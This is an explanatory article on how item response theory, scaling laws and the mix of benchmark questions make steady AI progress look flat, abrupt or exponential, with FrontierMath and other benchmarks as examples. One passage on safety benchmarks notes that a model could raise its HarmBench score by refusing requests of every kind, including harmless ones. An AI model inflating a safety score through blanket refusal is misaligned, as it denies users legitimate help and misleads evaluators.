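# Why steady gains in AI ability can look logarithmic or abrupt on benchmarks

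## Loss, ability and accuracy as measures of progress

Researchers track the progress of AI systems mainly by testing them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with fixed marking rules, and accuracy is the share that a system gets right, so 12 right answers out of 48 make an accuracy of 25%. Developers also track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most people want to know how able a system is, but nothing measures ability directly, so researchers infer it from loss and test answers. Loss, ability and accuracy are related by curves rather than straight lines, so steady improvement can look like a plateau, a sudden jump or runaway growth, depending on what a chart plots. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind school and aptitude tests, describes the curve relating ability to the chance of a right answer.

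FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates the difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model earns one point or none for each problem. When the test came out on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% a few days later, which corresponds to three correct answers out of 48. Fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6%, or 40 problems out of 41. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch's data, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that began later that month, on 29 September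 2026.

Mathematical ability may have jumped in those fourteen months, but steady progress would produce much the same record if the problems were nearly equal in difficulty. Scores would stay low until ability approached that level, then rise quickly as models became able to solve most of the problems at about the same time.

### Why two scores cannot settle it

Percentages are awkward for measuring steady gains because they can't go below 0 or above 100. Odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no upper limit. A chance of 80%, for example, means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39, and have no limit in either direction. An even chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a lower chance has negative log-odds. The logistic function converts log-odds x back to a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so log-odds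 of 1.39 give a chance of 80%.

Equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in percentage points. An increase in log-odds from 0 to 2 raises the chance of success from 50% to 88%, while an increase from 2 to 4 raises it only to 98%.

Suppose each model has a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that a test is assumed to measure and that researchers infer from many answers. Each item (a single question or task) has a difficulty on the same scale, equal to the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The simplest assumption is that the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Item response theory refines this assumption. If all Tier 4 items were equally hard, a model scoring 5% would be 2.9 units below their difficulty, and a model scoring 97.6% would be 3.7 units above it. The table shows two invented histories that begin and end at those scores.

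| Months after launch | Steady progress: ability minus difficulty | Steady progress: accuracy | One jump: ability minus difficulty | One jump: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% | −2.9 | 5% |
| 3.5 | −1.3 | 22% | −2.9 | 5% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 59% | −2.9 | 5% |
| 10.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 3.7 | 97.6% |
| 14 | 3.7 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 97.6% |

Anyone who knows only the first and last rows cannot choose between them or tell how large the gain in ability was. The figure of 6.6 units calculated above depends on an assumed steepness. If the chance of success rose ten times as steeply with ability, a gain of 0.66 units would produce the same two scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. When they vary little, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability produces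 a large gain in score.

Scores from the months in between fit neither a lack of progress followed by a sudden jump nor a steady rise. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from October 2025, scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% by about January 2026, against an earlier best of 19%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and LLM Reference lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6% in late April. A steady rise would have put the best score above 80% by then. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

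Progress may have sped up in the spring of 2026, but the test also changed in those same seven weeks. Epoch AI released a revised version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026 after finding many faulty problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Digital Applied reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly unchanged. If no model could earn the point on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the original test was about 62%, and a score of 39.6% meant solving nearly two thirds of the sound problems. The spring jump would then be a good deal smaller. This worst case is probably too harsh, since a flawed question can still have an answer that the grader accepts.

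GPT-5 Pro was tested on both versions, which allows a small check. It solved six of 48 problems (12.5%) on the original test and eight of 41 (19.5%) on the revised one. The two scores are not fully comparable, because the testing conditions changed between the runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised tenfold the amount of text a model may read and write while working on a problem. The same page gives a margin of 6 points either way on a score of 19%, so with fewer than fifty problems, much of the month-to-month variation is chance.

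A near-perfect score on Tier 4 also leaves a great deal of mathematics that AI systems cannot yet do. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem, and its proofs had to pass a computer check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. A chart of progress on that benchmark alone would have shown a flat line at zero for the whole period in which Tier 4 scores rose from near zero to near perfect.

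### From training compute to accuracy

The horizontal axis so far has been time, but much of the debate about AI progress uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. By that rule, a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²² operations. Because compute varies by factors of thousands and millions, charts usually show it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The distance from 10²² to 10²³ is the same as the distance from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second step adds ten times as many operations.

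Most of the classic evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token. At each position in a held-out text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39.

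A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data from many training runs, that relates loss to compute or to another input such as model size. In the usual form, the loss has a floor that no model could go below, and the part above the floor (the reducible loss) shrinks by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. If the floor is 1.7 and the reducible loss starts at 1.00 and shrinks by 20% each time, the total loss goes from 2.70 to 2.50 and then to 2.34.

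Four links lead from compute to a benchmark score:

training compute → pretraining loss → latent ability → chance of success on one item → benchmark accuracy

This example uses invented numbers to connect loss, ability and accuracy. The loss follows the scaling law just described. Ability rises by 1.5 units each time the reducible loss shrinks by 20%, and the logistic function converts ability minus difficulty into a chance of success.

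| Training compute (operations) | Pretraining loss | Latent ability | Chance of success on one item of difficulty 3 | Accuracy on four items of difficulty 0, 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.70 | 0.0 | 5% | 16% |
| 10²³ | 2.50 | 1.5 | 18% | 32% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.34 | 3.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.21 | 4.5 | 82% | 68% |
| 10²⁶ | 2.11 | 6.0 | 95% | 84% |

Every column describes the same five models. Judged by loss, progress is slowing, since the last tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by half as much as the first. Ability rises by the same amount at each step. Accuracy on the single item barely changes at first, rises 32 percentage points in each of the two middle steps and then levels off, while accuracy on the four-item benchmark rises 16 to 18 points at every step.

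Each link can change the shape of the curve, and the numbers above assume relationships that researchers have to find out. The step from loss to ability is the least certain. The example assumes that ability rises in proportion to the percentage fall in loss. If it rose in proportion to the absolute fall instead, the gains in ability would shrink as the reductions in loss did, and every later column would change shape too.

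The last two links are flat at both ends, where differences between models don't show. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. At the other end, two strong reasoning models would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, so the test would not separate them.

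OpenAI's own results contain a milder case. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.0% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. The gains differ partly because GPQA Diamond scores were already near the ceiling, but they still differ in log-odds, at about 0.3 and 1.8. The rest of the difference could arise because accuracy rises more steeply with ability on one test than on the other, or because the new model improved more at one kind of work than at the other. A single number for ability can't represent the second possibility.

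Some gains in ability do not come from lower pretraining loss. Developers train models further after pretraining, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and they can let a model work longer on each problem. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The Tier 4 record over time therefore reflects several causes, and nobody can isolate the effect of training compute from it.

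### Logarithmic, abrupt and exponential

Three words recur in arguments about AI progress, and each has an exact enough meaning once the axes are fixed.

Progress is logarithmic in compute if every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. For example, accuracy might be 20% at 10²² operations, 30% at 10²³ and 40% at 10²⁴. These points form a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis but a flattening curve on an ordinary one, because the second gain of ten percentage points takes ten times as many additional operations as the first. People who call the same data "steady" or "diminishing" may be looking at these two charts. If developers multiply their compute by ten at regular intervals, logarithmic progress in compute produces a straight line when plotted against time.

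A rise is abrupt if most of it falls within a small part of the range of compute or time. How small is a matter of choice, and the choice of axis matters just as much. Suppose models range from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, and accuracy goes from near 0% to near 100% between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. That last step takes up one sixth of a logarithmic axis, where the rise looks abrupt, but 90% of an ordinary axis, where it looks gradual. A rise between 10²¹ and 10²² would look abrupt on both. The dispute over whether large models acquire abilities suddenly depends partly on such choices. Taken at face value, the Tier 4 scores rose abruptly by this definition. Slightly more than half of the rise from 5% to 97.6% came in the seven weeks between late April and mid-June 2026, about an eighth of the period, but Epoch also repaired the test during those weeks.

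A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period, such as going from 10 to 20 to 40 at six-month intervals. Accuracy cannot do this for long because it stops at 100%, but odds have no upper limit. Between launch and GPT-6 Astra, the odds of success on Tier 4 rose from 1:19 to 40:1, a factor of 760. If the log-odds had risen in a straight line, the odds would have doubled about every six weeks. The same results would then have produced an S-shaped curve for accuracy, a straight line for log-odds and an exponential curve for odds.

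The same thing happens with widely used measures. Ho and colleagues rated models on a common ability scale and found that the best models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. They then related this scale to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Their formula makes the time horizon an exponential function of ability, so a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year.

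## How item response theory models success on a question

Item response theory can be used to compare the results of pupils who answer different questions on a school test. It provides a formula for the chance that a given test taker answers a given question correctly, and methods for estimating the quantities in the formula from a table of right and wrong answers. The formula has three common versions.

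### Three formulas for an item curve

The one-parameter version is the assumption already used above, that the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. With θ for ability, b for difficulty and σ for the logistic function, it reads:

P = σ(θ − b)

This is called the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Plotting P against θ gives the item curve, an S-shaped line that passes through 50% where ability θ equals difficulty b. Every item's curve has the same shape, and a higher b moves it to the right. If one model is 1 unit more able than another, its odds of success are about 2.7 times as high on every item.

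Some questions separate weaker from stronger models much more sharply than others. The two-parameter version allows for this with a second number for each item, its discrimination a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The statistician Allan Birnbaum set out this version in 1968, and the psychometrician Frederic Lord developed its uses in a 1980 textbook, *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems*. The curve still passes through 50% at θ = b, but its slope there is a/4. Near that point, a gain of 0.1 in ability adds about 5 percentage points if a = 2 and just over 1 if a = 0.5. Curves with different slopes cross, so which of two items is harder can depend on the ability of the model being tested. A model of ability 0 has a 50% chance on an item with a = 0.5 and b = 0, but 12% on an item with a = 2 and b = 1. A model of ability 2 has a 73% chance on the first item and 88% on the second.

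On a multiple-choice test, even a very weak model gets some answers right by guessing. The three-parameter version adds a floor c for the chance of success:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

With four options and random guessing, c is 0.25. It can be lower if a tempting wrong option attracts weak models, as Land and Bikel (2026) note in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. At θ = b, the chance of success is now halfway between the floor and 100%, rather than the 50% it would be without guessing. The floor also flattens the lower part of the curve, which makes weak models harder to tell apart.

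| Ability minus difficulty | One parameter | Two parameters (a = 2) | Three parameters (a = 2, c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 26% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 34% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 99% |

### From answers to an ability estimate

Suppose two models, X and Y, each answer three items whose parameters are already known.

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Model X | Model Y |
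|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | right | right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | wrong | right |

Both models score two out of three. Estimating their ability starts with a candidate value of θ. The chance of a model's pattern of answers at that value is the product of the chances of its three individual answers. At θ = 1, the chances of success on the three items are 73%, 73% and 50%, so the chance of X's pattern is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.50, or about 27%, and the chance of Y's is 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.50, or about 10%. Repeating this calculation for other values of θ shows which value makes each pattern most likely.

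| Candidate ability | Chance of X's pattern | Chance of Y's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 9.8% |
| 1.34 | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The maximum-likelihood estimates of ability are 0.50 for X and 1.34 for Y, the values at which their patterns of answers are most likely. A shortcut is to find the ability at which the formula's predicted total equals the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. That sum is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for X and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 for Y. Y's estimate is higher because item 3 counts twice as much as item 2.

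The extra credit comes from item 3's discrimination, not its difficulty. If all three items had a discrimination of 1, both models would get an estimate of 0.80, because Y's failure on an easier item would offset its success on the hard one. Under the Rasch formula, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability, regardless of which items they were. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, proves that among formulas depending only on ability minus difficulty, only the logistic one has this property. Anyone who treats plain accuracy as a full summary of ability is therefore assuming that all items discriminate equally.

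The assumption of equal discrimination fits real data poorly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark's marking rules favour, such as refusing a harmful request. Likelihood tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, and estimates of *a* varied roughly tenfold within each one. However, the one-parameter formula scored better on seven of the eight under a criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters. Some of the tenfold spread is probably noise, because each comparison had hundreds of items and only about 170 models, but the likelihood tests make it unlikely that all of it is noise.

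Adding a guessing floor helped on only one of those benchmarks, where models mostly write free text. The floor matters more for multiple choice. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the two- and three-parameter formulas to each pick the most informative half of a test. The two selections overlapped by 92% on open-ended mathematics problems but only 59% on multiple-choice questions.

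Three items are far too few for a firm estimate. Each item contributes a²P(1 − P) of information, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information. It is about 0.95 for both X and Y, which is larger than the 0.84 gap between their estimates. A model with a perfect score has no finite estimate, since a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. GPT-6.1 Sol's 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4 therefore shows only that its ability is well above the difficulty of those problems. Researchers often get a finite number by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

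### Estimating items and abilities together

Researchers don't know the item parameters beforehand, so they must estimate both these and the models' abilities from a table of answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, hold the item parameters fixed while they find the abilities that best fit the answers, then hold those abilities fixed while they find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item. They repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing, though this does not guarantee the best solution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead estimate the item parameters first, by averaging over an assumed bell curve of abilities, and then estimate each model's ability.

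However large the table, it can't settle the zero or the unit of θ. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged too. Every predicted chance stays the same, so no data could favour one set of numbers over another. (The Rasch formula fixes the slope at 1, which leaves only the zero free.)

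Researchers therefore set the scale by convention, usually by giving the tested models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.5 then means one and a half standard deviations above that group's average. Adding a batch of stronger models would lower the other models' scores, unless the researchers kept some items or models fixed as anchors. Takayama and Shimizu standardise separately within each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, so an ability of 1 in psychology is not comparable to a 1 in algebra. Choosing a unit this way does not show whether it corresponds to any real amount of ability.

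### Whether language models fit the assumptions

All three formulas assume that one number describes a model's ability, that its answers are independent once that number is known, and that each item has the same curve for every model.

The evidence against a single ability is strongest for collections of unlike benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of their eight benchmarks, then looked for underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between these estimates. One quantity explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three quantities refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing HarmBench's harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model could raise its HarmBench score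 by refusing more requests of every kind. Every statistical criterion indicated more than one underlying quantity, though some indicated two and others three.

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the non-profit AI institute Ai2, extends the formula to several abilities at once. Ai2's researchers fitted it to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. They found two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning, and found the same two when they repeated the analysis.

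Some benchmarks measured something other than what their usual label suggests. Researchers commonly group BBQ, a test of reliance on social stereotypes, with safety benchmarks, but its results followed general reasoning much more closely. One question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong just by losing track of who is who. Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, fell as reasoning improved, because Ai2's scoring rewards models for withholding the knowledge or not having it. A rising curve on such a benchmark could mean that models were becoming safer or merely less capable.

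*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues the opposite, that language models may need only one dimension because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text, whereas human test takers show several distinct abilities. Within some subjects, the evidence supports this idea fairly well. Takayama and Shimizu found that the main pattern of correlation between items was 12.7 times as strong as the next in high school psychology, but only 1.7 times as strong in abstract algebra. Guessing may account for part of that difference, because the algebra questions were very hard for the mostly older models in the data, and nearly half of them did not separate stronger from weaker models at all.

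A single ability score can also fail to describe how models perform within one benchmark. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, one derived from Phi-3 and one from DeepSeek-R1, got 3,253 and 3,239 items right, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right. This disagreement alone is weak evidence that a single score is inadequate, since two equally able models with an even chance on every item would disagree on about half of them.

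An ability estimate can hide a systematic pattern in a model's answers. In a task called Web of Lies, one model got all 122 items right where the correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another did the reverse. Each model almost certainly gave the same answer every time. Both scored about 50%, so the formulas would give them nearly the same middling ability.

Luo and colleagues added a term to the Rasch formula for each model's tendency to succeed when a particular answer was correct. Leaving that term out of the final scores moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. These were extreme cases; the median model among the 1,348 moved 61 places. Allowing for further interactions between models and items improved predictions of withheld answers, which shows that models also differed in ways that neither the task nor the correct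 answer explained. The overall ranking still roughly holds for most models, but it predicts poorly which questions a given model will get right.

The same Web of Lies answers violate the independence assumption, under which success on one item gives no further information about success on another once ability is known. For the model that succeeded only on "Yes" items, success on one of them predicts success on the others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that answers can be dependent even when a model has no memory between questions. Shared content, such as a passage that several questions concern, is enough to link the answers.

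Ignoring such links makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose ten questions depend so heavily on one passage that a model gets either all or none of them right. Together they provide only as much information as one question, but the formula counts them as ten, so the standard error based on those questions is about a third of what it should be.

An item's curve can shift with the language of the question and with how answers are marked. Dhar and colleagues tested about a hundred models on translated versions of two benchmarks and compared the item parameters across languages. On the mathematics problems, which they gave in 11 languages, agreement about the order of difficulty was 0.54 on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (identical). Agreement about discrimination was only 0.19. They traced the instability to particular items rather than whole languages.

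Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models on two public leaderboards for the same exam and found that the models' estimated abilities differed systematically between the two. One leaderboard marked the chosen answer right or wrong, while the other recorded the probability the model gave the correct option. A model that puts 60% on the correct option earns a full point under the first rule and 0.6 under the second. When they converted the probabilities into right and wrong answers, the average scores on the two leaderboards became much closer.

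### How testing models differs from testing people

Human tests often have thousands of test takers and a modest number of questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test takers and far more questions, and that the models' abilities may form clusters rather than a bell curve. Having few models mainly makes the estimates of the item parameters less accurate. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in those estimates was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. The error in the ability estimates shrank in the same way as the number of questions grew.

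Discrimination is hard to estimate from a small group of models. If all the weaker models fail an item and all the stronger ones succeed, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimate of a grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how much this matters by randomly splitting their models into two halves. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Adding prior assumptions that limited extreme values raised the figure to 68%.

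Many models are also near copies of one another, because developers adapt the same base models and release several versions. A hundred such variants provide less information about an item than a hundred unrelated models would. Land and Bikel excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar, which left 114. On agentic benchmarks, where a model works through a task with tools, the test taker is the model together with its scaffold, the software that runs it. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the ability estimate then partly reflects the scaffold.

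Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a question and its answer, which makes the item easier for that model than for an equally able one. One way to look for it is to check whether a model agrees with wrong answers in the key unusually often. Land and Bikel searched for wrong answers by finding items on which more able models agreed with the official answer less often. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong answers, according to a check that relied on AI models. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong answers, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of benchmark, but its answers alone don't show which.

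When a model has to choose an option straight away, researchers can often read the probability it gives to each one, which they can't do with a person. A correct answer given 95% probability then counts for more than one given 40%. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 test takers with known probabilities to a group of 100 marked only right or wrong improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 marked right or wrong.

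Probabilities for the wrong options also help predict results. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities of all the options for 189 models and 31,554 items, and predicted unseen results better than formulas based only on right and wrong answers. But these probabilities are not available for many commercial models, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability to use.

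Researchers can also put the same question to a model many times in separate sessions, whereas a person would remember it. If the model's answers vary, the share that are correct is a direct estimate of its chance of success on that item. If that chance is 50%, a hundred attempts give a standard error of 5 percentage points, though they still come from only one test taker. Researchers can use these estimates to test the Rasch formula. For example, if two models have chances of 50% and 73% on one item, the formula predicts that on an easier item where the first has an 88% chance, the second will have a 95% chance.

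## How the mix of questions shapes a benchmark's curve

A model's expected accuracy on a benchmark is the average of its chances of success on the individual items. The benchmark curve shows how this average changes with ability. Under the two-parameter formula, a benchmark of N items has the curve:

accuracy(θ) = (1/N) × Σ σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the discrimination and difficulty of item j, and Σ sums over all items. Every item curve is S-shaped, but the average of these curves can take many other shapes, depending on how the item difficulties are distributed.

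### Why accuracy rises where the items are

As ability increases, the chance P of success on an item rises at a rate of aP(1 − P) per unit of ability. With a = 2, the rate is 50 percentage points per unit when ability equals the item's difficulty, 21 points when they are one unit apart and 4 points when they are two units apart. The slope of the benchmark curve is the average of these rates across all items, so accuracy rises fastest where many items have difficulties close to the model's ability. Much easier and much harder items add almost nothing to the slope because the model already gets nearly all the easier ones right and still gets nearly all the harder ones wrong.

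Two invented benchmarks show how much the mix of questions matters. In both cases, ability rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in training compute, and every item has a discrimination of 2. The items on the first benchmark all have a difficulty of 5, while those on the second are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10.

| Training compute, relative to the first model | Ability | Accuracy, all difficulties at 5 | Accuracy, difficulties from 0 to 10 |
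|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 40% |
| 100 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 88% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 98% | 70% |

The same five models' scores rise abruptly on one test and logarithmically on the other. On the first, 76 of the 96 percentage points gained come in the two middle steps. On the second, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points only while ability stays well inside the range of difficulties. At an ability of 10, accuracy is 96.5%, and the next tenfold increase adds only about 3 points.

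Raising the discrimination from 2 to 20 would make the first curve ten times as steep. It would leave the middle of the second curve almost unchanged, because the slope there depends only on how widely the difficulties range. The same sudden rise is therefore better evidence of a real jump in ability on a benchmark with widely spread difficulties than on one whose questions are almost equally hard.

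Many benchmarks probably fall between these two. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and all items have the same discrimination a, the benchmark curve is close to a logistic curve with steepness a / √(1 + πa²s²/8). For a = 2, the steepness is 2 when s = 0, 1.2 when s = 1 and 0.5 when s = 3. This is why Ho and colleagues can describe a whole benchmark with one logistic curve and interpret its slope as a sign of how much the tasks vary. A shallow slope could also mean that the items discriminate poorly.

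In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) predicted how scores grow with compute by averaging item curves. They studied 6,612 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Estimated ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as in the invented example. They then divided each benchmark into easier and harder questions, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easier ones alone, and predicted its results on the harder ones. The predictions were close on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and ability estimated on ARC Easy also predicted the curve on the harder ARC Challenge.

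This is good evidence that the same series of abilities can produce different curves on different sets of questions, at least for small models. The measure was the average probability that a model gave to the right option, which tends to rise more smoothly than accuracy. Truong and colleagues needed other models' answers to estimate the difficulty of the harder questions, so the method can't forecast scores on a new test.

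The difficulty of the questions also determines how much further a score can rise. *GIM* (2026) presents a benchmark of 820 tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. The strongest system tested had an estimated ability of about 1.63, and many items had difficulties above that. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found that many items in the multiple-choice exam MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro no longer challenged 72 models released after June 2024. The same gain in ability would raise scores much more on GIM than on a test made up mostly of such easy items.

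### Floors, ceilings and faulty items

Guessing raises the bottom of the curve, and faulty items can lower the top. The next table again uses the benchmark whose items all have a difficulty of 5. One column adds a 25% guessing floor, and another makes a tenth of the items faulty, so that every model fails them.

| Ability | No distortion | 25% guessing floor | 10% faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
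| 3 | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| 4 | 12% | 34% | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 62.5% | 45% |
| 6 | 88% | 91% | 79% |
| 7 | 98% | 99% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90% |

A guessing floor of 25% leaves only 75 percentage points for the whole rise, which makes early progress harder to see. On a test of 100 such items, the gain from ability 3 to ability 4 is about 2.9 times its standard error without guessing, but only 1.2 times with it. Subtracting the floor and dividing by the remaining range restores the curve's shape but not the lost precision.

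The curve flattens at the top as models pass the hardest items. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. That limit can be well below 100%. If models fail a share e of the items because the official answers are wrong, accuracy levels off at 1 − e.

Converting accuracy to log-odds does not remove this effect. Without faulty items, the log-odds in the table rise by 2 for each unit of ability. With a tenth of the items faulty, they rise by only 0.14 between abilities 7 and 8. Ability is growing as fast as before, but progress appears to have nearly stopped on both measures.

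Faulty questions and labels account for much of the remaining error on some older tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that they caused most of models' apparent mistakes on the majority of the near-saturated benchmarks it examined. Almost every model still made some real mistakes on the cleaned-up benchmarks, so these faults did not explain the entire gap below 100%. Newer tests also contain errors. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of problems across all its tiers.

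Faults can also raise scores. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in which a model must change a program so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review using AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. If models always failed broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 73% or 66%, depending on the count. Leading models had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier.

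Part of the explanation is that some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Even if models passed all of those tasks, the limit would be only about 75%, so they must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or missing instructions. They may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the solutions during training, and the totals alone can't show which.

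The items auditors choose affect which faults they find. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an earlier audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Checking failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it will miss many tests that accept wrong ones.

An item that every model fails may be faulty or just very hard. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that required a series of requests to simulated online services. On 18 of the 226 multi-part tasks, no model ever passed. Reference solutions did pass, so the tasks were solvable, but the grader checked steps that the instructions did not mention. The average pass rate on multi-part tasks was 77.0% with these 18 included and 83.7% without them. If the missing instructions caused the failures, better models may never pass these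 tasks, but if the tasks are merely hard, scores could start rising again once models become capable enough.

### Clusters of difficulty and gaps between models

A benchmark curve can rise, flatten and rise again if the items form an easy group and a hard group. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of 2 and half a difficulty of 8, again with a discrimination of 2. As ability goes from 1 to 9 in steps of one, accuracy is 6, 25, 44, 49, 50, 51, 56, 75 and 94%. Between abilities 4 and 6, a hundredfold increase in compute adds less than 2 percentage points. Someone who saw only models in that range might conclude that more compute had stopped helping, although ability was still rising at the same rate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* would call this stagnation rather than saturation, because the scores are far from the top.

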